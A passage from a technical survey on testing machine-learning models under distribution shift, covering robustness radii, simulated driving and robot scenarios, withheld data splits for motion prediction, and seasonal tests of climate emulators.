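The researchers tested this on new versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar had made by carefully repeating the original collection procedures. Standard prediction sets contained the right answer for 88 percent of the new CIFAR-10 images, short of the 95 percent target, and for 80 percent of the new ImageNet images, short of the 90 percent target. The adjusted sets came closer to their targets or exceeded them, whichever way the researchers estimated the radius, and were not much larger than the standard sets. The test was fair because the researchers estimated the radius from the original images alone.

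The ImageNet result also helps show how large a shift measured in nats is. The share of missed answers rose from 10 to 20 percent, as in the worked example, so the two image collections must differ by at least 0.044 nats. If a careful attempt to reproduce a dataset causes a shift at least that large, a much smaller radius is hard to defend for a model that will be used in a new country.

The damage also depends on the direction of the shift. In another experiment, Cauchois and colleagues reweighted nine regression datasets and used prediction sets with a fixed radius of 0.01, this time measured by chi-squared divergence, which averages squared differences in the weights. One dataset's reweighted version was 3.65 away from the original, but the sets' average coverage stayed above the target, so most of that shift apparently did not harm the model.

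The procedure also requires the evaluator to choose the smallest slice to consider instead of choosing the radius directly. A minimum of a tenth of the cases would usually give a larger radius than a minimum of a third. The researchers acknowledge that finding the right level of robustness remains an open problem.

### Shifts in directions absent from the training data

Even a large amount of past data may also not show what a shift would do. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2024) studies this problem for linear models trained on data from several environments, such as different laboratories.

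Suppose a model predicts an outcome from two inputs, and only the first has ever shifted between environments. The second input rises and falls with the outcome, but the data can't show whether it affects the outcome or whether a hidden factor moves both. If its true effect could be anything from −2 to 2 and it later shifts by s, ignoring it adds up to 4s² to the model's squared error. Giving it a weight of 1 adds up to 9s², because the true effect might be −2 and (−2 − 1)² = 9.

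The evaluator can therefore calculate only a range for the worst-case loss. Kostin and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case loss any model can guarantee keeps growing in proportion to the squared size of the unseen shift, but levels off as shifts grow in directions that occurred in training. If the unseen shift may be large, the best model does not use inputs that move in that direction, even though they improve predictions under normal conditions. If the unseen shift is small, the best model still uses them in part.

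Kostin and colleagues tested the consequences on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data contained untreated cells and cells in which an experimenter had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. The test data mixed cells with the same gene suppressed and cells with a different one suppressed. When all test cells had the same gene suppressed as in training, anchor regression and DRIG, which protect against stronger versions of past shifts, performed best. When a third of the test cells had a different gene suppressed, both did worse than ordinary least squares, which has no protection against shift. The method that Kostin and colleagues designed for unseen directions of shift had a fairly steady error, and its advantage grew with the share of these cells.

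An evaluator who tested only familiar changes would have chosen the wrong method. Multiplying past shifts by a safety factor doesn't solve this, because a change that never occurred in the past is still zero after multiplying. The new method needs a limit on the unknown effect, like the range from −2 to 2 above, and the evaluator can't get that limit from the data. The theory also covers only linear models, though the gene experiment suggests that it is still useful when real data don't fit its assumptions perfectly.

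### Four sources for a bound

Past variation is the first place to look for a limit. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets this limit, a radius, from forecast errors. It trains a model to use current conditions to predict a radius that should contain most errors. If the target is 90 percent of errors, training penalizes a radius that is too small nine times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. The radius can then grow in turbulent periods and shrink in calm ones, but only as far as past errors justify.

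A large dataset doesn't by itself justify a small radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most theoretical guarantees require a radius that shrinks to zero as the training data grow. Such a radius protects against an unrepresentative sample, but it may be too small to cover a later shift, such as when a hospital with ten million records changes its testing policy. The radius in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also shrinks as data accumulate, but those data come from the population where the model will be used. That is a good reason to reduce the radius, though it requires cases with known outcomes from that population.

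Experts can help before such data exist if they are asked in units they know. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses two estimates for each numerical input: a range for the shift and the probability that the shift will stay inside it. An expert might be 90 percent sure that a recorded waiting time will shift by no more than 10 minutes. The method assumes that shifts follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Under that assumption, the expert's answer implies a 1 percent chance of a shift of more than 20 minutes, which the expert should also check. Equal tails are doubtful if, for example, everyone expects waiting times to rise.

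Physical limits are the hardest to dispute. A laboratory can't process more samples than its machines can handle, and a hospital can't test more than 100 percent of its patients. But these limits are often too wide to be useful. In this example, they would allow a hospital to test all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

An evaluator can use a tolerated loss to find how large a shift would be a problem, then compare that size with the other three limits. Li and colleagues find that when training a model, setting a radius works better than setting a tolerated loss if the size of a shift is known but not its direction. A tolerated loss can work better if the direction is known but people greatly underestimate the size, as when a company knows that demand will rise but expects too small an increase. These results concern training, so they are only a rough guide for evaluation.

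The four sources can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Here they are for the spam filter, with invented answers from the expert and the owner:

| Source | Limit on the share of parcel notices | Filter's error rate at the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past variation | 40%, the highest share so far | 2.6% | The next December may break the record |
| Expert judgement | 55%, according to a courier company | 3.2% | The expert may be wrong or have an interest in the answer |
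| Physical limit | 100% | 5.0% | No real inbox comes close |
| Tolerated loss | 50%, calculated from the owner's tolerance | 3.0% | The calculation doesn't show whether 50% is likely |

The filter passes if the owner relies on past variation and fails if the owner believes the courier company. But the disagreement is now about whether parcel notices could exceed half of all mail, and someone can investigate that by looking at order forecasts or asking other mail providers.

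All four limits apply only to the share of parcel notices, so an evaluator who used them would not have considered the fraud wave, in which that share stayed at 10 percent. A divergence ball with a radius of 0.056 nats would have included the wave, but would have raised the reported worst-case error rate from 4.9 percent to 6.8 percent.

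## Simulating conditions that the data do not contain

Neither those four limits nor the divergence ball covers the filter owner's expansion into Portugal, because the old mail contains no Portuguese messages to reweight. Suppose a tenth of next year's mail is Portuguese and the filter's error rate on the rest stays at 1.4 percent. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 1.4% + 0.1 × e, where e is the error rate on Portuguese mail. Based on the old data, e could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 11.3 percent, and more old mail wouldn't narrow that range.

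If the old data contain no Portuguese messages, the evaluator has to collect or invent some. For cars and robots, collecting real examples of new conditions can be slow or dangerous, so engineers often simulate them. Simulation can cover conditions missing from the old data, but the test results then depend on whether the simulated cases resemble real ones.

### From a sentence to a test drive

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes driving situations at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, so a simulator or a test track can reproduce it exactly.

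Take a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead of an automated car. The functional scenario could be "on a dry motorway, a slower car cuts in and brakes". The other two levels might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car's speed | 60 to 130 km/h | 108 km/h (30 m/s) |
| Other car's speed | 40 to 120 km/h | 72 km/h (20 m/s) |
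| Gap after the cut-in | 5 to 80 m | 30 m |
| Other car's braking | 0 to 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

A logical scenario can also specify correlations between parameters and impose conditions, such as that the other car must be the slower one. The evaluator turns a concrete scenario into a test case by adding a criterion for passing, which here is that the cars don't collide.

Suppose the automated car starts to brake half a second after the cut-in, at 6 m/s². It travels 15 m before braking and 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m while braking, so it stops after 90 m. The other car stops after 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m. The automated car therefore needs a gap of 40 m, but it has only 30 m, so it crashes. The same calculation for other braking rates gives:

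| Other car's braking | Gap needed | Result with a 30 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 m | Pass |
| 2 m/s² | 20 m | Pass |
| 4 m/s² | 40 m | Crash |
| 6 m/s² | 57 m | Crash |

At these speeds and this gap, an evaluator who left the other car's braking out of the logical scenario would have found no problem.

Each set of values here stands for one event, whereas each value of δ in the hospital example stood for a whole distribution of patients. To get a test distribution, the evaluator also has to specify how often each set occurs, and Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include probability distributions for this purpose. If the scenario gives only ranges, the worst case is again the worst single event, a car that cuts in 5 m ahead and brakes hard, and every automated car would fail that test.

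### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

Regulators use a different kind of limit to exclude such events. UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes it as the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. Paragraph 5.1.1, in the copy hosted by Lexploria, forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation provides two driver models that determine which collisions count as preventable in three types of motorway event.

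Suppose a driver model brakes as hard as the automated car but starts after 1.2 seconds instead of 0.5. If the other car cuts in without braking, the modelled driver needs a gap of 20 m to avoid a collision. The automated car must then avoid every such collision at gaps above 20 m, although it could physically avoid those above 13 m. In the scenario above, where the other car brakes at 4 m/s², the modelled driver would need 61 m, so the crash at 30 m wouldn't count as preventable.

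This limit differs from the four in the spam example because it depends on what a driver could handle as well as on what is likely to happen. It keeps evaluators from failing a car for a crash that nobody could have avoided. But it also depends on the assumed reaction time, and here each extra tenth of a second excludes gaps up to a metre longer from the test.

The ranges also change when the permitted use changes. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to the copy hosted by MarkLines. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. A set of cut-ins designed for the original limit would not include any like the example above.

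A related text on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, describes automated systems as able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" within their operational design domain. Neither that phrase nor "reasonably foreseeable" sets a number, so someone still has to decide how small a gap is reasonable to expect.

### Choosing among a million cut-ins

Adding the duration of the lane change and the grip of the road makes six parameters. Ten values of each give a million concrete scenarios. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need 116 days to run them all. A seventh parameter, also with ten values, would raise that to more than three years.

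Random sampling avoids this growth because its margin of error doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If 1 percent of 10,000 randomly chosen cut-ins end in a crash, the margin is ±0.2 percentage points, the same as for a classifier that misreads 100 of 10,000 digits. But rare crashes are easy to miss. If one cut-in in 100,000 ends in a crash, a sample of 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none.

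An evaluator can reduce this problem by simulating dangerous cut-ins more often and then giving each one less weight. If short gaps with hard braking appear ten times as often as they should, each one gets a tenth of the usual weight. This is importance sampling again, but the evaluator now controls which cases the data contain and can include every relevant kind.

Menzel and colleagues mention other ways to choose representative values, such as testing the ends of each range or combining values systematically. One option is to test every pair of values from different parameters, which takes at least 100 tests for six parameters with ten values each. These tests could easily miss the crash in the example, which depends on both speeds, the gap and the braking together. Menzel and colleagues also point out that these methods don't show how many tests are enough.

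Knowledge of the physics can further reduce the number of tests. If a longer gap never makes a crash more likely, the evaluator can find the smallest safe gap by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most four tests instead of ten. Doing this for 1,000 random combinations of the other five parameters takes at most 4,000 tests and gives the smallest safe gap for each, which is more informative than a crash rate.

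### Graded shifts from an image generator

For photographs, there is no short list of physical parameters that covers everything that could change. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, instead vary the input of an image generator. The generator takes a category, such as "dog", and a long list of random numbers called a latent code, and turns them into a picture. The same code always gives the same picture, and a small change in the code gives a small change in the picture. Friedman and Chowers trained classifiers on pictures from one region of possible codes and tested them on pictures from other regions:

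| Shift | Training codes | Test codes | What controls the severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Half of a sphere | A half of the same size, turned | The angle of the turn |
| Extend | Half of a sphere | A larger part of the sphere | The angle beyond the original edge |
| Truncation | Codes near the centre | Codes farther out | A scale factor |

They define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

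intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap) / (size of the test region)

If the half-sphere turns by 45 degrees, a quarter of the new half lies outside the old one, so the intensity is 0.25.

This figure probably understates the shift, because the formula does not account for how densely codes fill each part of a region, as Friedman and Chowers acknowledge. Their codes for small images have 3,072 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly always almost perpendicular. The recipe in their appendix therefore puts almost all codes in a thin ring about 45 degrees from the middle of the half-sphere. When the half-sphere turns by 30 degrees, the ring moves with it, and the old and new rings have almost no codes in common, even though the formula gives an intensity of only 0.17.

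The researchers used this method to imitate CIFAR-10 and ten categories of ImageNet. Their curves show that accuracy fell as each of the three shifts intensified, and that truncation reduced it the most. People would hardly notice many of the differences between the pictures.

Augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, raised the accuracy of every classifier and slowed its decline. But accuracy still fell by around 10 percent between the training distribution and the shifted ones.

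Doubling the number of training images from the same region made practically no difference to the robustness of a ResNet20, a small image-recognition network. When the researchers trained the same network on codes from the whole space, its accuracy didn't fall under the overlap shift. The test pictures were no longer new to the network, so this result doesn't show robustness to new conditions, but it does suggest that more data help only if they come from a wider range of conditions.

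For each test set, Friedman and Chowers measured the average distance from a test image to the most similar training image. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to this distance, and less steeply for classifiers trained with augmentation. An evaluator might use this relationship to predict the loss of accuracy at untested distances, at least for images from the same generator.

The severity is adjustable, but it is hard to say which severities are plausible because an angle in the space of codes, like a radius in nats, has no clear connection to a new camera or a new country. The method is therefore better for comparing classifiers than for predicting how well one will perform on future data.

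### Robots, before and during a run

Robot simulators have parameters with a physical meaning, such as camera position in centimetres, and can change conditions while the robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) uses both features to test robot policies, the programs that choose a robot arm's movements from camera images and a written instruction. It builds on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a box of cream cheese in a basket.

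The benchmark applies a transformation φ with parameters η to a task. In a static shift, η is fixed before the run, so the basket might start 10 cm to the left, for example. In a runtime shift, a trigger changes the task partway through, such as by moving the basket after the robot has picked up the cheese. The benchmark has 22 static and 20 runtime shifts.

The timing of a runtime shift depends on what the robot has done so far. Two policies can encounter different conditions in the same test if one reaches for the cheese earlier or from another side. In the sepsis and face examples, by contrast, the model did not influence which cases it received.

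The benchmark covers 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each of LIBERO's four groups. Without any shift, they succeeded in 89 percent of runs on average. The averages under each type of shift were:

| What changes | Example | Set before the run | Made during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and layout | The basket is in a new place | 45% | 43% |
| Scene | Clutter or different lighting | 74% | 63% |
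| Observations | Blurred or frozen images | 47% | 78% |
| Execution | Delayed or repeated commands | 10% | 79% |
| Robot | The arm starts in, or jumps to, a new position | 70% | 58% |
| Instruction | The same request in other words | 87% | 89% |
| All shifts | | 57% | 63% |

Success rates varied widely between policies. The 10 percent average for execution comes from a single shift in timing. Under that shift, 15 policies succeeded in at most 5 percent of runs, while LingBot-VA, which predicts future video as well as movements, succeeded in 87 percent.

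Changes during a run can be easier or harder to handle than changes made beforehand, depending on what changes. LingBot-VA succeeded 29 percent of the time when the basket or other destination moved during the run, compared with 57 percent when it had moved beforehand. For camera changes, it succeeded 61 percent of the time when the shift came during the run and 6 percent when it came beforehand. A camera shift during a run can be temporary, while one set beforehand lasts for the whole run, so the two may differ in severity as well as timing.

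LIBERO-Pro2.0 sets the size of each shift separately for each task and has no scale of severity. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, provide one for changes to the robot's hardware and setup. They vary eleven properties, one at a time, at five levels each. The success rates are averages over all eleven properties and eight policies:

| Level | Camera turned by | Robot's base moved by | Success rate |
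|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0° | 0 cm | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 1 cm | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm | 50.9% |

The type of change mattered as much as the level. At level 3, success fell to 45 percent when the main camera was in a different place, but stayed at 93 percent when the policy received inaccurate reports of the arm's position. Success fell to 15 percent when the robot received commands at a quarter of the normal rate, although Cui and colleagues had predicted in writing that changing this rate would do little harm. An evaluator who chose tests based on that prediction might have left this one out.

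These levels are physical sizes, so an engineer can compare them with a real robot. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) instead sorts its 10,030 tasks into five levels by how accurate four existing policies were on them. The success rate of the policy in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) fell from 90.5 percent at the lowest level to 56.3 percent at the highest. Sorting tasks this way makes some decline likely if a new policy tends to fail on the same tasks as the earlier four. The levels also don't show how large a change in the world the policy can tolerate.

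As with the image classifiers, training helped mainly against changes like those in the training data. Cui and colleagues compared two versions of one policy, one of which had extra training on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. When the main camera was moved, the version with extra training succeeded 79 percent of the time and the other 59 percent. When the robot's wrist camera was moved, which the extra training didn't cover, the two versions performed about equally.

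### Telling a failed policy from a faulty test

A low success rate can mean that a policy is fragile or that the simulator has made the task impossible. The simplest way to rule out the second is to find something that succeeds. In one LIBERO-Pro2.0 test, an object blocks the area around the basket just before the robot puts something in it. On the grocery tasks in this test, 16 of the 17 policies failed every time. LingBot-VA succeeded every time, so the tasks were possible and the failures came from the policies.

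The same reasoning applies to Control+Shift. Friedman and Chowers usually left out the imitation ImageNet pictures at the largest scale factor because their artefacts were so strong. Subtler defects could also have caused errors on other pictures. But the ResNet20 trained on the whole space classified the pictures in the overlap shift without any loss of accuracy, so those pictures must have contained enough information to identify the category.

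If no policy succeeds under a simulated change, running a controller that knows about the change can show whether the task is still possible. Cui and colleagues simulated a calibration error that rotated every commanded movement by up to 25 degrees. They replayed a human demonstration with each command rotated back by the same angle. The corrected replay succeeded about as often as the original demonstration, so the error hadn't made the tasks impossible.

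Such a check can be wrong. An early version for changes in the command rate wrongly indicated that even mild changes made tasks impossible, because it replayed commands without using the arm's current position. A scripted controller that did use the position solved most of the conditions.

Camera changes need a different check, because they can put an object out of view. In 5 percent of the runs with changed cameras, an object needed for the task was never visible. Missing objects can't explain the largest drops. In one test with the main camera moved, a policy fell to 23 percent although the necessary objects were visible in every run.

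Evaluators can also count doubtful cases both ways. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports three LIBERO-Plus tasks with contradictory records of success. Counting all three as failures gives an overall rate of 80.01 percent, and counting them as successes gives 80.04 percent, a difference of only 0.03 percentage points.

The results for combined shifts in LIBERO-Pro2.0 are more doubtful. The paper concludes that policies able to handle two shifts separately may not handle them together. Its main evidence is three combinations that all change the shape of an opening and how an object fits into it. With this change alone, the five policies tested succeeded 70 to 88 percent of the time. In all three combinations, every policy's success rate fell to between 9 and 13 percent, even when the only addition was a new colour.

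Five different policies all scored suspiciously close to 12.5 percent, the score for solving one of the eight tasks and failing the rest. The combination of shifts may have made seven of the tasks impossible, perhaps because of a fault in how the simulator applies two changes at once. The creators had checked 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds by watching a policy called π0.5 attempt them, but the size of that set suggests they checked only single shifts. Running a scripted controller on the combined shifts could show whether the seven tasks are possible.

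Another combination is better evidence for their conclusion. π0.5 succeeded in 77 percent of runs when the destination moved and in 65 percent when the object dropped out of the gripper. It succeeded in 23 percent of runs with both problems, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the two were independent.

### From the simulator to the real world

Even a valid simulated test may not predict what happens outside the simulator. Neither of these two robot benchmarks includes trials on a real robot, so nothing directly confirms their success rates. Cui and colleagues add that their mildest levels don't represent measured drift in real equipment.

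The best evidence that simulated shifts can predict real ones is still the X-ray study by Stammel and colleagues. Its generated images predicted the effect of a new scanner well for chest X-rays and less well for mammograms. The study compared changes in performance rather than absolute performance, which is probably the safer use of a simulator because generated images can lower a model's performance even without a deliberate shift.

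The robot benchmarks LIBERO-Pro2.0 and LIBERO-RIG use the same simulated tasks and both test timing, but a different policy did better on each. Under the timing shift in LIBERO-Pro2.0, LingBot-VA scored 87 percent and π0.5 scored 1 percent. In LIBERO-RIG, π0.5 had an average success rate of 85 percent across five changes in the command rate, while LingBot-VA had 32 percent on the one group of tasks it attempted. A delay and a different command rate are separate faults, and a policy can tolerate one without tolerating the other. An engineer who knows only that a robot's timing may be unreliable couldn't tell from these results which policy to use.

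Where a fault enters the simulator also matters. Cui and colleagues first added errors only to the arm position reported to the policy, and success rates didn't change. When they added the same kind of error to the position used by the controller that moves the arm, one policy's success rate fell from 96 to 47 percent at an error of 2 cm. A faulty sensor on a real arm would affect both, so the first test alone would have greatly underestimated the harm from such a fault.

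Simulations leave out some real changes. LIBERO-Pro2.0 doesn't vary mass or friction, and it simulates a dropped object by placing it somewhere within reach, although a real tin might roll off the table. In the cut-in example, the other car follows its planned speed whatever the automated car does, while a real driver might see the danger and accelerate.

Simulated failures can be useful even without an accurate failure rate. For example, the unexpected sensitivity to command rate gives an engineer a specific fault to test on a real arm. Anyone who wants to rely on the rate needs to run some of the same cases in simulation and on the real system. Concrete scenarios can be repeated this way. A test track can reproduce a simulated cut-in with the same speeds, gap and braking. The evaluator should compare how close the cars came as well as whether they collided. If the closest distance is 4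 m in simulation and 1 m on the track, both tests count as a pass, but the simulator overestimates the distance by 3 m and will miss crashes at shorter gaps.

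## Using part of the recorded data to stand for the future

Recorded cases are real, so evaluators don't have to check whether a simulator produced them correctly. To test a model's robustness to distribution shift, they can measure some property of every case, withhold the cases at one end of the scale from training, and test the model on those.

An evaluator who splits the data at a cut-off can see more clearly what changed than one who splits by site or year, and can move the cut-off to make the test milder or harsher. The withheld cases represent the future only if future data shift in the same direction.

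### Three axes in one set of driving scenes

Automated cars need to predict how road users will move over the next few seconds. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) tests models for this task by re-dividing existing recordings with two functions. The characterisation function c describes each scene s with a number or list of numbers, c(s). The splitting function f uses that description to label the scene "seen" or "unseen". The models train only on the seen scenes and are tested on the unseen ones. With recorded cut-ins, for example, c could measure the gap between the cars, and f could label the 15 percent of scenes with the shortest gaps as unseen.

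The researchers divided about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways:

| Axis | What c describes | What f withholds |
|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | The number of road users who, according to human annotators, don't affect what the car does | The 15% of scenes with the most such road users, who are then deleted from the scene |
| EgoSafeShift | A safety score, which is higher when other road users' movements conflict with the car's path | The 15% of scenes with the highest scores |
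| Environments | The layout of the roads, as a list of numbers | The groups of similar layouts that differ most clearly from the rest |

A fourth, random split served as a baseline. Each split used 70 percent of the scenes for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing. The researchers trained four published networks, with between 1.5 and 27.2 million parameters, on each split.

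Each network predicts six possible paths. One of the five error measures is the distance between a road user's true final position and the nearest of the six predicted ones. Another is the collision rate, the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 cm of another road user's true path. The table shows how much these errors changed from the validation scenes, which resemble the training data, to the test scenes. The last column is an average over the four networks.

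| Split | AutoBot, final position | SceneTransformer, final position | Wayformer, final position | MTR, final position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −1% | +1% | +1% | 0% | +1% |
| BackgroundAgents | +27% | +23% | +21% | +21% | −24% |
| EgoSafeShift | +21% | +8% | +11% | +11% | +30% |
| Environments | +37% | +17% | +8% | +8% | −5% |

Of the three shifts, the average collision rate rose only in the dangerous scenes in EgoSafeShift, even though that shift was the mildest on average when judged by final positions alone.

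The fall in collisions under BackgroundAgents is weak evidence of robustness, because the researchers had deleted most of the road users from those scenes, leaving fewer for a predicted path to hit. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how the networks would cope with heavy traffic. This axis both re-divides the data and alters it, and the table doesn't show the effect of each change separately.

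### What a shared dataset makes comparable

If one study tests a model on unfamiliar roads and another tests it on dangerous scenes from a different dataset, the results may differ because of the sensors, cities or labelling methods. Here all three axes use the same recordings, networks and error measures, so differences between datasets can't explain why MTR's error rose by 21 percent on one axis and 8 percent on another.

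The three test sets also contain mostly different scenes. Two random selections of 15 percent would share about 8 percent of their combined scenes (0.0225 / 0.2775). Environments overlaps with each of the other two axes by 9 percent, which is close to chance. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift overlap by only 1 percent, so the scenes with the most irrelevant traffic are rarely the most dangerous ones.

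But withholding the same share of scenes on each axis doesn't make the shifts equally large. The top 15 percent may barely differ from the rest on one axis and be extreme on another. The researchers also trained each network only once per split. They attribute all the differences to the shifts, but retraining a network from a different random start can also change its error, so small differences between networks mean little.

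Navarro and colleagues summarise the results in two scores, both based on ratios of errors. The quality score compares a network with Naive, a small model that sees only the car's own past movement and knows nothing about the road or other traffic. The stability score compares a network with itself under the random split. For each error measure, it takes the ratio on the validation scenes and the ratio on the test scenes and calculates their geometric mean. For Wayformer's final-position error on EgoSafeShift, this gives

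√[(2.306 / 2.113) × (2.327 / 2.356)] = 1.04

The score partly measures how difficult the scenes are. A score above 1 is supposed to mean that the network did better than under the random split, but its error was 11 percent higher on the dangerous scenes than on the validation scenes. The score is high because withholding the dangerous scenes made the validation scenes easier (the error was 2.113 m instead of 2.306 m).

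Naive has the highest average stability because it ignores the road and the other traffic, so changes in them don't affect its predictions. But its final-position error on the three test sets was between 2.6 and 4.8 times Wayformer's. Naive is more useful as a rough check on how hard a test set is to predict. On the unfamiliar road layouts, its final-position error fell by 5 percent while the error of all four networks rose. Those roads were mostly long and straight, and motion on them was probably no harder to predict, so the networks' errors most likely rose because the layouts were unfamiliar.

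### Seasons in place of a warmer climate

Climate researchers have a more systematic way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, which they need because the models they test will have to work in a climate that no one has observed yet.

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells far wider than a cloud. One such model, E3SM-MMF, runs a detailed cloud simulation inside each cell, which takes a lot of computation. A machine-learning model called an emulator can replace this simulation. It takes the temperature, humidity, wind and other conditions in a column of air and predicts how clouds and other small-scale processes will change them. ClimSim, a standard dataset for training such emulators, contains about 100 million examples from ten simulated years. Researchers normally train on the first eight years and test on the last two.

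The simulated climate is stationary, meaning the seasons repeat with no long-term trend. The last two years therefore have the same distribution as the first eight, and testing on them is equivalent to testing on a random split. Splitting these data by year in any other way cannot produce a warmer test climate either.

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, divide the data by season instead. They might train an emulator on winter in the northern mid-latitudes and test it on summer in the same region. They treat this change as an X-shift because the laws of physics are the same in both seasons. An emulator that has learned those laws, and not just patterns specific to winter, should still work in summer and in a warmer climate. Climate scientists already reason this way about physical models, for example when they use the retreat of snow each spring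 to estimate how much snow loss will add to long-term warming.

The researchers checked this substitution on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They took 200 designs for a small neural network that predicts monthly precipitation and trained two versions of each. They trained one version on a single season and tested it on the opposite season. They trained the other on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that did better across seasons also tended to do better across decades.

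In the fourth region, four decades of climate change affected the designs too similarly to rank them. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues suggest that evaluators can recognise such regions in advance by comparing test errors with training errors, but this requires data from the later period, so it can't be done for a climate that hasn't arrived. Evaluators can also use seasonal errors only to judge which designs do better, not to predict how large the errors will be in 2060.

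### The relative-error ratio

Summer may simply be harder to predict than winter, for example because it has more thunderstorms. To allow for this, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divide by the error of an emulator trained on the test season itself:

e(i, j) = L(trained on i, tested on j) / L(trained on j, tested on j)

L is the average loss, i is the training season and j is the test season. Suppose a winter-trained emulator has an error of 10 in winter and 15 in summer, and a summer-trained one has an error of 12 in summer. The winter-trained emulator's error is 1.5 times as high in summer as in winter. A factor of 12 / 10 = 1.2 reflects the harder season, and the remaining factor, the relative-error ratio of 15 / 12 = 1.25, reflects the shift.

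They applied this to seven emulator designs, including the five best entries in a public ClimSim competition. Training each design on four regions and four seasons, with three random starts, produced 336 emulators. Each was tested on the three seasons it hadn't trained on, for 1,008 tests in total. The researchers measured each shift by energy distance, which compares the typical difference between cases from two seasons with the typical difference between cases from the same season.

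The ratio generally rose with the size of the shift. The correlation of the ratio's logarithm with the energy distance ranged from 0.45 to 0.57 in the four regions and from 0.34 to 0.54 for the seven designs. These correlations cover 906 of the tests, and the missing tests are all from three designs in the southern mid-latitudes.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work outside its training distribution. The trend supports the weaker conclusion that larger shifts tend to cause larger losses of accuracy. Even at a correlation of 0.57, the size of the shift accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratio. For emulators trained on September to November, the correlation was 0.21.

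One reason is that energy distance counts all input variables, including those that hardly matter for a given prediction. Across all variables, spring is further from winter than autumn is. But the heat that the air radiates down to the ground depends mainly on temperature and humidity, and spring is closer to winter in both, so winter-trained emulators predicted this heat better in spring than in autumn.

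The ratio was sometimes below 1. Emulators trained on September to November predicted some cloud changes in June to August better than emulators trained on June to August did. The autumn data were better for training because they covered nearly the whole range of summer values and included more extremes. The denominator depends on both how difficult the test season is to predict and how good its own data are for training.

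A low ratio also doesn't make a model the best choice. Among models predicting radiation at the ground, a set of physical formulas with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy between seasons, but an ordinary neural network was more accurate in every season. Splitting the network into parts for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the relevant inputs, made it more robust than the ordinary network and more accurate than the formulas in its training season.

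The ratio could also help with the driving scenes, but the reference network would have to train on the withheld scenes, which are only 15 percent of the data. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator would have to train both networks on equally small sets. The evaluator could not train a reference model for the real future, because no data from it exist yet.

### Emissions scenarios as parametrised futures

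Climate science also has robustness sets that reach beyond the present climate. Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are scenarios of how society and its emissions might develop this century. In SSP5-8.5, the 5 stands for a society whose growth is based on fossil fuels, and the 8.5 is the approximate extra heating of the Earth by 2100, in watts per square metre. The shift parameter is the year-by-year trajectory of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. A physical climate model calculates the resulting climate, which gives evaluators reference answers that are correct according to that model.

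An emulator can learn from some scenarios and be tested on others. Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues did this with ArchesClimate-SSP, an emulator of an entire French climate model, in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026). They trained it on simulations of the past and on five scenarios. They withheld three others from training but used two of them while designing the emulator, so only the third, SSP5-3.4, was a completely fresh test. In that scenario, carbon dioxide peaks around mid-century and then falls.

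For land temperatures in 2090–2100, ArchesClimate-SSP had a typical error of 0.97 °C under SSP5-3.4. MESMER-M, an established statistical emulator, had an error of 1.10 °C, even though it received the correct global temperature for each year. Under SSP4-3.4, MESMER-M was slightly better, with an error of 0.94 °C against 0.98 °C for ArchesClimate-SSP. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, since training ArchesClimate-SSP from three random starts gave errors from 1.04 to 1.26 °C under SSP4-3.4.

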